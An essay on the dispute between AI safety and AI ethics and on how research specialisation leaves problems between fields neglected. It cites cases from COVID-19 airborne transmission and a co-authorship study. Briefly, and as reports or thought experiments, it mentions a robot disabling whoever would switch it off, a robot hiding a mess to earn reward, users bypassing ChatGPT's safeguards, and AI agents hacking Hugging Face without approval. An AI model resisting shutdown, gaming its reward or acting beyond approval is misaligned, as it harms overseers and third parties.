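# Specialisation in AI research, and whether AI safety and AI ethics should cover each other's problems

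## What are AI safety and AI ethics, and what is the dispute between them?

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields of research on the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways or that people misuse, and they focus mainly on advanced systems. AI ethics researchers study the moral and social effects of AI, mainly of systems already in use, including discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of accountability. Each field has its own conferences, methods and funders, and for several years people in each have accused the other of ignoring what matters.

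It isn't obvious whether one field of AI research deserves blame for ignoring a serious problem that belongs to another. Nobody blames cardiologists for failing to cure cancer, but a hospital would deserve criticism if every specialist assumed a patient's infection was someone else's job.

### The two fields and their neighbours

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the fields differ mostly in emphasis. In his account, AI safety deals with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, so its main concern is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics deals with biased systems, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use. Much current safety work is less apocalyptic than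 his description suggests. Researchers test, for instance, whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

People in two neighbouring fields largely decide whether and how the findings of AI safety and AI ethics are used. Those in AI regulation write and enforce the rules for AI, and those in AI engineering build and run the systems.

| Field | Typical methods | Where the work appears | Who mostly pays |
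|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Experiments on models, mathematical theory, tests for dangerous abilities | Machine-learning conferences, AI companies' reports, online forums | AI companies, philanthropists, some governments |
| AI ethics | Audits of systems in use, measures of fairness, interviews, philosophical and legal analysis | The FAccT and AIES conferences, journals in law and social science | Universities, public research funders, foundations, some companies |
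| AI regulation | Legal drafting, consultation, standard-setting, enforcement | Statutes, guidance, technical standards | Governments, with industry paying for much of the work on standards |
| AI engineering | Training, testing against requirements, monitoring | Products, technical documentation, engineering conferences | Companies |

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as one such funder.

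The name "AI safety" also covers safety engineers, who take little part in the dispute. Francis Rhys Ward's *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) distinguishes them from researchers who worry about machines smarter than humans. Safety engineers set requirements for a system such as an autonomous vehicle, then gather evidence from tests, verification and expert knowledge that the system meets them. The other community studies how to give a very capable machine goals that match people's. Ward uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. AI ethicists direct their criticism at this second community's work.

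AI safety and AI ethics also overlap. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users had bypassed its safeguards and got it to produce racist slurs and drug recipes. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them face the same problem, because the leading companies do not know how to control their systems. A chatbot's slur concerns AI ethics because it can hurt people, and AI safety because the developer tried and failed to prevent it.

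### Where the fields came from

AI safety began with arguments about machines that did not yet exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was warning about them in the early 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Häggström argues that it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world, that people may build one fairly soon, and that its goals may differ from human ones unless they take great care. Two further claims support the last step: almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Häggström grants that this argument is not a proof.

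For a long time it was unclear what a scientist could do about any of this. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had gone on leave to OpenAI, recalled in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that he had kept his distance from about 2006 for that reason. He argued that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to show when it has gone wrong, and the field seemed to have neither. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, moved the subject closer to ordinary machine learning, with a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's designer has to stop it from knocking over a vase on the way to the dirt, or from covering up a mess to earn its reward. The robot also has to learn when people can check only a little of its work, try new things without doing damage, and cope with a building unlike the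 one it trained in. Aaronson dated the real change to systems such as GPT-3, on which researchers could test whether safety measures worked.

AI ethics took shape around harms that people could already document. Typical subjects include software that marks down women's résumés and facial recognition that works worse for some groups. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace the field to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the social study of how science and technology develop). The field gained two conferences in 2018, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

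Given these histories, "schism" is a poor word for the dispute. In a post carried by OODA Loop, a commentator told journalists that the word is ahistorical, which seems right. A schism requires an earlier unity, but Bristow and colleagues describe communities from different disciplines that in many cases have had little to do with each other.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Writers often call the concerns of AI ethics "near-term" and those of AI safety "long-term". Häggström wants to drop these labels because it is confusing to call something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen this decade. In 2020, the most careful forecast he knew of put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years. Bristow and colleagues add that "near-term" is also wrong, because bias and inequality will be around for the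 foreseeable future, and that the labels make AI safety sound farsighted and AI ethics short-sighted.

The labels fit even less well in 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone onto the internet and done things nobody had approved. Texas Public Radio recounts that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was far less serious than human extinction, but it is a harm that has already happened and is of the kind safety researchers study.

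### The quarrel of 2022 and 2023

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that AI ethics and AI alignment, the branch of AI safety concerned with a system's goals, were two communities that "despise each other". He admitted he was oversimplifying, but explained that each side thinks the other has missed the point entirely. He said they also differ in politics, with the ethics people mostly on the left and the alignment people often centrists or libertarians.

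The dispute reached the newspapers in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It drew more than 31,000 signatures. It cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Margaret Mitchell and others, who objected to the campaign. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

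Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she had founded. DAIR (2023) objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the rapid growth of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. It blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions. The two sides disagreed less about solutions than about the problems. The reply endorsed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions.

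A second statement, one sentence long, followed in May. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Complaints from AI ethicists then increased.

Häggström expected the two sides to accuse each other about equally, but he reports that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, and that safety researchers seldom objected to ethics work as such. He is a party to the dispute, however, and calls for silence are only one way to do harm. Bristow and colleagues record a different grievance among ethicists, that safety researchers dismiss their expertise and that some ethicists have lost their jobs for speaking up. The best-known case is that of Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after refusing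 to take her name off the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

### The camps in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post had more than 70 million views, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, but President Trump did not. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears "made up", and that Coxon had released no documents to support his claims.

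The argument had become about how fast AI should develop. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorted the main figures by whether they wanted to slow AI down, speed it up or do something in between. Someone concerned about biased hiring software has no obvious place on that scale. NPR's guide of 26 September, which Texas Public Radio carried, distinguished more groups, including accelerationists, a nationalist "tech right", a populist right worried about jobs and child safety, "safetyists" and effective altruists. It listed AI ethics as a separate camp that wants society to deal with the harms AI is already causing.

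That camp had not changed its position. On 1 October, two days after Trump and several technology executives signed voluntary safety standards, Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that talk of existential risk was overblown. In her view, the companies advertise faulty products as all-powerful and lobby to regulate themselves in order to escape liability under existing law. In November she spoke to Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, about the environmental damage from data centres, which she considers largely unnecessary.

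The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to call loss of control imaginary, as the 2023 reply did. It does little to weaken Gebru's point about liability, because a company whose software breaks into another company's computers has a legal problem whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

### Three complaints

People in this dispute tend to make three complaints together: that a field works on the wrong problem, takes resources from another field, and leaves a problem uncovered. DAIR made all three in its 2023 reply to the pause letter, where it called the feared machines imaginary, warned of the danger of distraction, and listed harms that the letter left out. Each complaint needs a separate answer, because any one of them can be true while the others are false.

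Whether a field works on the wrong problem depends on how likely and how bad the problem is. Bristow and colleagues think the two fields disagree partly because they differ on how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible eventually, while ethicists put the chance in the foreseeable future near zero. Their values also differ. Safety researchers tend to count everyone, including future people, while ethicists give priority to those who are worst off now. Häggström complains that ethicists rarely say why they consider the risk negligible, but Bristow and colleagues list several reasons that some ethicists give, including that safety researchers assign probabilities without evidence and do not explain how AI would cause a catastrophe. Safety researchers also criticise ethics work, likening research on algorithmic harms to rearranging the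 deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

The charge that one field takes resources from the other is a claim about cause and effect, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the problem that field studies is real. Interest in one field may use up a fixed pool of money and attention, or it may enlarge the pool for both, and only evidence can show which.

When one field omits a problem, another may already be studying it. The pause letter did not mention exploited workers, but the people who replied to it were already working on the subject. An omission becomes a gap when no field treats the problem as its own, or when the problem arises only where two fields' subjects meet.

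Specialisation is a weaker excuse for anyone who claims to speak for the whole subject. Bristow and colleagues report that ethicists object to the alignment community presenting its priorities as impartial and in the general interest of humanity. A group that ranks all the dangers of AI for the public must justify what it omits. The same applies to DAIR when it tells the public which dangers to disregard.

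## Why do researchers specialise, and what does it cost?

Researchers specialise mainly because nobody has time to learn everything relevant to a modern research problem. Specialising is usually worthwhile, since a community of specialists tends to solve more problems than the same number of generalists. But some problems fall outside every specialism, and a fact that everyone in one field knows can stay unknown in a neighbouring one for decades.

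### The burden of knowledge

People can't inherit knowledge the way they can inherit a factory, so everyone spends years learning before they can add anything. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argued that if the total stock of knowledge keeps growing, new researchers can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for research, or learn a narrower subject. People with narrower knowledge need colleagues who know the rest, so teams grow as expertise narrows.

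Jones illustrates this with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to the history Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who did.

To see whether this pattern was general, Jones used 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 categories of technology. He found the ages of about 56,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes against a public website of birthdays. Among those who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

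Specialisation is harder to measure. Jones looked at how often inventors working alone changed technological area from one patent to the next, assuming that specialists find it harder to switch. These switches became about 6% rarer each decade. He left out teams because one can learn little from a team's patent about what each member knows, and a group of narrow specialists can move between areas as easily as one inventor with broad knowledge.

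None of these trends proves the theory by itself. The inventors whose ages Jones found were not a random sample, and teams might have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication or new habits about whom to name on a patent. His comparison between technologies is better evidence. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and lone inventors of such patents were less likely to switch areas afterwards. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41.

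Surprisingly, inventors in fields with more to learn did not start later. The average age at the first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field partly for the income they expect. They avoid fields that pay too little for the training required and move into fields that pay well until the advantage disappears, so about the same amount of education is worth having in every field. The amount someone learns is the breadth of their expertise multiplied by the depth of the subject, so with the same education, people in a subject twice as deep cover half as much of it.

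If Jones is right, researchers specialise mostly because their time is limited, and telling them to be more curious won't change that. An AI ethicist who keeps up with research on model internals, or a safety researcher who studies discrimination law, has less time for their own field.

### Why a community gains from dividing its work

Even if all researchers could learn everything, they should not all use that knowledge in the same way. Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, makes this argument about rival methods for solving a single problem. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography is more promising than guessing at the structure and building models, so each of them sensibly chooses crystallography. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

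Kitcher gives each method a ceiling, which is its chance of success with an unlimited number of workers. In the simpler version of his model, each extra worker closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the first few workers matter most. He also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which keeps the algebra short. It is then better to divide the workers whenever

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

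where p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings of the better and the worse method, N is the number of workers, and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra effort. A split therefore makes sense if there are many workers, if a few people can get far with either method, or if the methods are about equally promising.

Kitcher leaves these quantities as letters, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose twenty chemists are looking for the structure, the ceilings are 50% for crystallography and 30% for model building, and k is 0.2, so that each extra chemist closes about 18% of the remaining gap to their method's ceiling. If all twenty use crystallography, they have a 49% chance of finding the structure. If eleven use crystallography and nine build models, the chance is about 70%.

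Chemists who simply pick the best method will not produce that split, but Kitcher argues that ambition can. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. A crowded method then gives each chemist a poor chance of winning, even if it is the better method, because so many people share its chance of success. With the numbers above, chemists who care only about the prize keep switching until fourteen use crystallography and six build models. The group's chance of finding the structure is then 68%, close to the best possible and far above that of the high-minded chemists.

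Kitcher thinks real science has benefited from people who back the weaker side. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Du Toit may have been unreasonable given the evidence then available, but geology benefited from his work.

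The argument is weaker in a second version of the model, where the first few people working on a method achieve little and progress speeds up only once there are enough of them. A single chemist then gains nothing by leaving the popular method, so everyone in a large community can get stuck on it. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this problem because they can move a whole group at once.

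This second version probably better describes a neglected subject with no journal, courses or senior people. Kitcher says little about dividing people between fields. He remarks at the end of the paper that self-interest may help there too, but that the difficulty of retraining may hinder this.

### Credit for being first

Scientists compete for credit, and most of it goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Philosophers call this the priority rule. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) defends it as a way of allocating effort, though it looks unfair to someone who finishes a week late after years of work. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so giving little credit for second place encourages researchers to choose projects where they would add something.

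The mechanism is less exact than Kitcher's and Strevens's models suggest. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that the models' results depend on unrealistic assumptions, as Weisberg describes on his research page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. For example, the models assume that scientists know what everyone else is working on, but researchers who don't know that a problem is crowded won't leave it for that reason.

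Second place is also worth more than the pure rule implies. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* describes a study by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein of more than 1,600 races to determine protein structures. Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years than the winners and were almost 20% less likely to appear in a leading journal. A researcher who can expect about four-fifths of the winner's citations after coming second has only a modest reason to avoid a crowded problem.

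Credit can also reward the wrong work. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) points out that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, because a replication is never first. Society needs replications because a false discovery has no value. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, the rush to publish first also lowers the quality of the work. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examined how his own mechanism can fail and leave far too many researchers on one programme.

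All these failures occur because a researcher's rewards depend on how much their peers value a result, and peers may value it more or less than society does. The difference can be large for a problem that lies between two fields, because the people who would benefit from the answer don't sit on the committees that hire and promote the person who finds it.

### Ten researchers and three problems

An invented example shows why specialisation is useful and how it can leave a problem neglected. Ten researchers face three equally important problems. The first two belong to established fields, and the third lies between them. One researcher working full-time on a problem has a 20% chance of solving it, so n researchers all fail with probability 0.8ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The expected number of problems solved is the sum of the three success probabilities.

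| How the ten researchers divide | Expected solutions |
|---|---|
| Five on each of the first two problems, nobody on the third | 1.34 |
| All ten work on all three, and each loses a fifth of their time to keeping up | 1.35 |
| Four, four, and two on the third, with no time lost | 1.54 |
| Four, four, and two on the third, who each lose a fifth of their time | 1.48 |

Turning everyone into a generalist achieves practically nothing here, because the community gains a third problem to work on but loses the equivalent of two full-time researchers. Moving two people does much better, because the first researcher on an untouched problem raises its chance of being solved by 16 to 20 percentage points, while the fifth researcher on a problem adds only 8.

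The conclusion about generalists depends on a guess that people lose a fifth of their time. If keeping up took only a tenth of everyone's time, spreading out would give 1.46, clearly better than leaving the third problem alone. The case for moving two people depends much less on the guess. They could lose nearly three-fifths of their time and the community would still do better than with a five-and-five split.

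With the same numbers, credit can prevent the move. When five people work on each of the first two problems, each has about a 13.4% chance of getting the credit for a solution. Someone who moves alone to the third problem, and loses a fifth of their time, has a chance of about 16.3%. They gain by moving if a solution there earns full credit, but they do better to stay if it earns less than about 82% of the usual credit because neither field quite regards the problem as its own. The community would have gained about twice as much from the move as it lost.

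The example generously assumes that the problems are equally hard, that the researchers are interchangeable, and that they work independently, so a lone researcher on the third problem achieves as much per hour as one with colleagues. If the third problem needed a critical mass of researchers, as in Kitcher's second model, two people might achieve nothing. The example also assumes that everyone knows about the third problem, but in practice people trained in the first two fields may not.

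### Why departments leave gaps

The psychologist Donald Campbell described how universities produce such gaps in *Ethnocentrism of Disciplines and the Fish-Scale Model of Omniscience* (1969). He saw a discipline as a cluster of narrow specialties that had ended up in one department, partly by historical accident. Some are close to the centre of the department's subject, while others are near its edge and may have more in common with work in another department.

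The department then decides as a group whom to hire, what every student must learn and who gets promoted. Most members know the central specialties best and think them the most important, so they hire more people like themselves. A specialist at the edge of the discipline has few allies and gets less credit for talking to people in another department than for talking to colleagues in their own. Over time, specialists cluster at the centre of each discipline, several of them doing nearly the same work, and few are left to study the problems between disciplines, even if nobody has decided that those problems are unimportant.

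Campbell wanted specialists to stay just as narrow but to specialise in different places, so that each one's knowledge overlapped a little with that of their neighbours, like the scales of a fish. No single specialist would have to cover everything. He did not want universities to train people to master two disciplines, because he thought almost no one could do it and that trying produced shallow work. The two researchers on the third problem in the example above are specialists of the kind he wanted.

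Campbell's proposal fits well with Jones's later findings, because it doesn't require anyone to learn more than a person can. It is harder to reconcile with how researchers get jobs. Departments have the money, and Campbell's specialists would have to find employers, referees and students while working at the edge of every department.

### When two fields each hold half of an answer

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a gap of this kind by reading medical papers. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten in the cold and cut off the blood supply. Some papers reported that patients often had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped too readily, and vessels that constricted too easily. Other papers, by researchers studying diet and heart disease, reported that fish oil thinned the blood, made platelets less sticky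 and relaxed the vessels. The two groups hardly ever cited each other.

In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), Swanson connected two separate literatures and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Anyone with access to a medical library could have found both halves of the argument, but no one had read both literatures. In 1989 doctors reported a small double-blind trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's alone, but it did not help those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

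The case shows that knowledge can be implicit in published papers without anyone having it. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much is lost as a result. Swanson looked for a promising connection and published one he found, and nobody knows how many equally plausible pairs of papers lead nowhere. The benefit was also modest. Still, his method required few resources and produced a hypothesis worth testing without a new experiment.

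### The price of crossing over

Researchers who try to work between fields seem to have more trouble getting funding. In *Interdisciplinary Research Has Consistently Lower Funding Success* (2016), Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua examined 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's main scheme for basic research. Applicants had to give codes for the fields their project drew on. The codes form a tree, with closely related subjects on neighbouring branches, so the team could measure how far apart a project's fields were and not just how many it listed. The further apart the fields were, the less likely the project was to be funded, even when the team allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of university.

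The study includes failed proposals as well as successful ones, which is a great strength because failed proposals rarely become public. But it doesn't show why the proposals failed. Reviewers may have been unfair to work they only half understood. The proposals may also have been worse on average, because it is harder to write a good plan for a project that spans two fields. Jones's theory would predict some of that even if reviewers weren't prejudiced.

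In a much larger study, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues, including Jones, analysed about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents to measure what happens when researchers move away from their earlier work. They measured how far an author had moved by comparing the journals cited in each paper with those the author had cited before. Of the papers by authors who had barely moved, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of papers by those who had moved furthest. This penalty has grown over the past five decades.

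Researchers may move because their old work was going badly, which would make moving look worse than it is. To deal with this, the team also looked at events researchers had not chosen, such as the retraction of a paper their work relied on and the arrival of COVID-19, and found a penalty there too. Citations are an imperfect measure, since a good paper on an unfamiliar subject may get few readers. But papers further from a researcher's earlier work were also less likely to be published, and patents further from an inventor's earlier work did less well in the market.

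So a young researcher who stays in one field is making a sensible choice, even leaving aside whether they are entitled to judge work outside their expertise. AI researchers seem to make the same choice, since people in AI safety and AI ethics write most of their papers with others from their own field. Moving may still benefit society despite the pivot penalty. A poorly cited paper on a neglected problem may be worth more to society than a well-cited one on a crowded problem, just as the first researcher on the third problem adds more than the fifth on the first. But the penalty falls on the researcher who moves, so if society wants people to move to neglected problems, someone else has to compensate them.

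### The airborne spread of COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most health authorities told people to wash their hands and keep a metre or two apart, but said much less about the air in the room. Their advice was based on a distinction in medical textbooks between droplets and aerosols. Droplets were wider than five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and supposedly fell to the ground close to the person who coughed them out, while aerosols were smaller and floated. Doctors called a disease airborne only if it spread by aerosols over a distance, as measles does.

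The five-micron line between particles that drop and particles that float is wrong as physics. The speed at which a small particle falls through still air grows roughly with the square of its diameter. A five-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, and air currents in a real room can keep it up for longer. A 100-micron particle takes about five seconds. If there has to be one line, it should be much nearer to 100 microns than to five.

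Katherine Randall, Thomas Ewing, Linsey Marr and colleagues traced the mistake in *How Did We Get Here* (2021). In the 1930s William Wells, an engineer, calculated which droplets would reach the ground before they dried out, and put the boundary at about 100 microns. Wells and others later studied tuberculosis, whose bacteria have to reach the deepest part of the lungs. Only particles of about five microns or less get that far. Randall and colleagues conclude that public health writers probably confused the two figures, and took the size at which a particle can reach the deep lung for the size at which it can float. Official guidance then repeated the number for decades. The number was doubly misleading for COVID-19, because the virus can also infect cells in the nose and throat.

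Many aerosol physicists could have spotted the error immediately, but they had little reason to read infection-control manuals, and the doctors who did read them had little reason to check the physics. The separation resembles the one in Swanson's case, except that it let a false belief persist instead of hiding a true one.

The World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media on 28 March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. In a scientific brief the next day, it cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that had reported no airborne transmission. This was weak evidence, because contact tracers who ask about close contacts will mostly find infections among close contacts. In early April, Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies aerosols, and a group of colleagues met with the WHO but failed to persuade it that the virus could spread through the air. In July, she and Donald Milton,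 a professor of environmental health, published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, supported by 237 other scientists. They asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding indoors.

The WHO responded within days. It now accepted that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, and recommended good ventilation, but still held that the virus spread mainly by droplets and close contact. In spring 2021 it said more clearly that people could catch the virus from aerosols that hung in the air indoors, but it did not call this "airborne" on its website until December 2021. In April 2024, after consulting experts from several disciplines, the WHO published new terminology that dropped the five-micron line. It now refers to "infectious respiratory particles" of all sizes, which people may breathe in at short or long range.

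An outbreak in a restaurant in Guangzhou shows how researchers' training affected what they saw. In January 2020, ten people from three families at neighbouring tables fell ill after lunch. The epidemiologists who investigated concluded that the air conditioning had blown droplets from one table to the next. A team including Yuguo Li, a mechanical engineer, later released a tracer gas in the restaurant and found that the tables had shared the same recirculating air, with only about one litre of fresh air per second for each person. They concluded that the customers had breathed in aerosols that built up because of poor ventilation. The two explanations lead to different precautions, moving the tables in the first case and opening a window in the second.

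Specialisation does not explain the whole delay. The evidence was less clear in early 2020 than it looks now. Most infections happened at close range, where it is hard to tell whether droplets or aerosols are responsible, and COVID-19 at first spread much less readily than measles, the usual model of an airborne disease. Doctors also had a historical reason to be suspicious of claims that a disease was airborne. In the early twentieth century, public health reformers such as Charles Chapin had fought the old belief that disease came from bad air, and they worried that people who feared the air would neglect hygiene.

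There were also practical motives. Hospitals were short of the close-fitting masks that staff would need against an airborne disease. Better ventilation costs far more than hand washing. And the WHO had told the world in capital letters that the virus was not airborne, so changing its mind was embarrassing. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, told *Science* in November 2022 that she regretted it had not said clearly and much earlier that the virus was airborne.

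Two comparisons, one between countries and one between periods, help to separate these causes. Japan had the same division between doctors and physicists, yet by March 2020 its government's advisers were telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. They had noticed that outbreaks clustered in badly ventilated rooms, and acted on the pattern without waiting for agreement about its physics. Specialisation therefore didn't make the mistake inevitable. Many of the people who wrote the WHO's advice plausibly didn't know before April 2020 that the five-micron line was wrong, but they could hardly have missed the objection after the letter of July 2020.

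Specialisation thus explains well how the error survived for more than half a century and why it was still in the textbooks when the pandemic began. It explains much less of the 17 months between the letter and the WHO's use of the word "airborne". Once the letter arrived, the WHO had heard from the right experts, and the remaining obstacles were how much proof it demanded, what a change would cost, and its reluctance to contradict itself. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people fell ill because of the delay. Governments also made their own decisions, and some ignored the WHO's advice on ventilation even after it improved.

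## How separate are AI safety and AI ethics in practice?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with people from their own field, and each field has subjects that the other rarely studies. But the fields are less isolated than they appear from the headline figures, because they study several of the same problems and a sizeable minority of papers in each at least mention the other.

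Three teams have measured the separation using thousands of papers. One examined co-authorship, and the other two focused mainly on the papers' topics.

### Who writes with whom

The most detailed figures on collaboration come from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

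Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "social scoring". Keywords alone worked badly. In a test on 225 papers whose subject was already known, the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers but also picked up 56% of the others. So they had a language model read each paper's title and abstract and decide whether it was mainly about safety or ethics. On a sample of 120 papers, the model agreed with the two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

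The language model only decided which papers to keep, and the keywords determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, one that matched only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and one that matched both counted as "mixed". This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Some keywords are odd guides to a paper's field. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one, so the label of a paper about explaining refused loans may depend on which word it uses.

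Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, and linked any two who had written one together. Their main finding is that 83.1% of the links join two people in the same field, either safety or ethics. This share is called homophily.

The figures for each field are lower, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how the overall figure can exceed both, but it follows from how they count. A link between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall total, but it counts against each field in that field's own figure. If there were 100 such links, the published percentages would imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Homophily would then be 277 out of 377 for safety, 214 out of 314 for ethics, and 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, overall.

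If the same people chose their co-authors without regard to field, only about half of all links would be between people in the same field. So the two fields look separate, but how separate they are is harder to tell, for three reasons.

Mixed authors, who have written both safety and ethics papers, make up 51.0% of the network. Roytburg and Miller write that over four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their own definitions rule this out. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, so homophily would be 100% in a network of only such people. Every link between the fields must involve a mixed author, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned the mixed authors to one field or the other, and they don't say how.

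The 51.0% includes researchers with only one mixed paper out of ten, so it doesn't mean that half of these researchers divide their time between the fields. If mixed papers were spread at random, someone with five papers would have a 39% chance of having at least one.

A more serious problem is that the same papers create both the links and the labels. When two people write a safety paper together, they gain a link and both move towards the safety label, so the method itself produces some homophily. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors and by rewiring the links at random. Both tests destroy the connection between a paper's subject and its authors' labels, so neither can show how much of the homophily comes from that connection. A better method would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

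There is also no baseline for the 83.1%. Specialists in any subject mostly write with other specialists in it, for the reasons Jones gave. The figure might be just as high for researchers in translation and computer vision, without indicating a schism between them.

### How far apart the authors are

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who have never written together but share a co-author are two steps apart. Five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author. The figure was 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and they conclude that something in the structure of the network impedes collaboration.

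Their figures for pairs within each field make this less clear:

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a given safety author than a given ethics author. AI ethics itself appears somewhat scattered, as one would expect of a field that draws on law, philosophy and several social sciences. Pairs of authors from different fields are the least connected only at three steps. By seven steps, the gap between them and the average pair within a field is no longer statistically significant.

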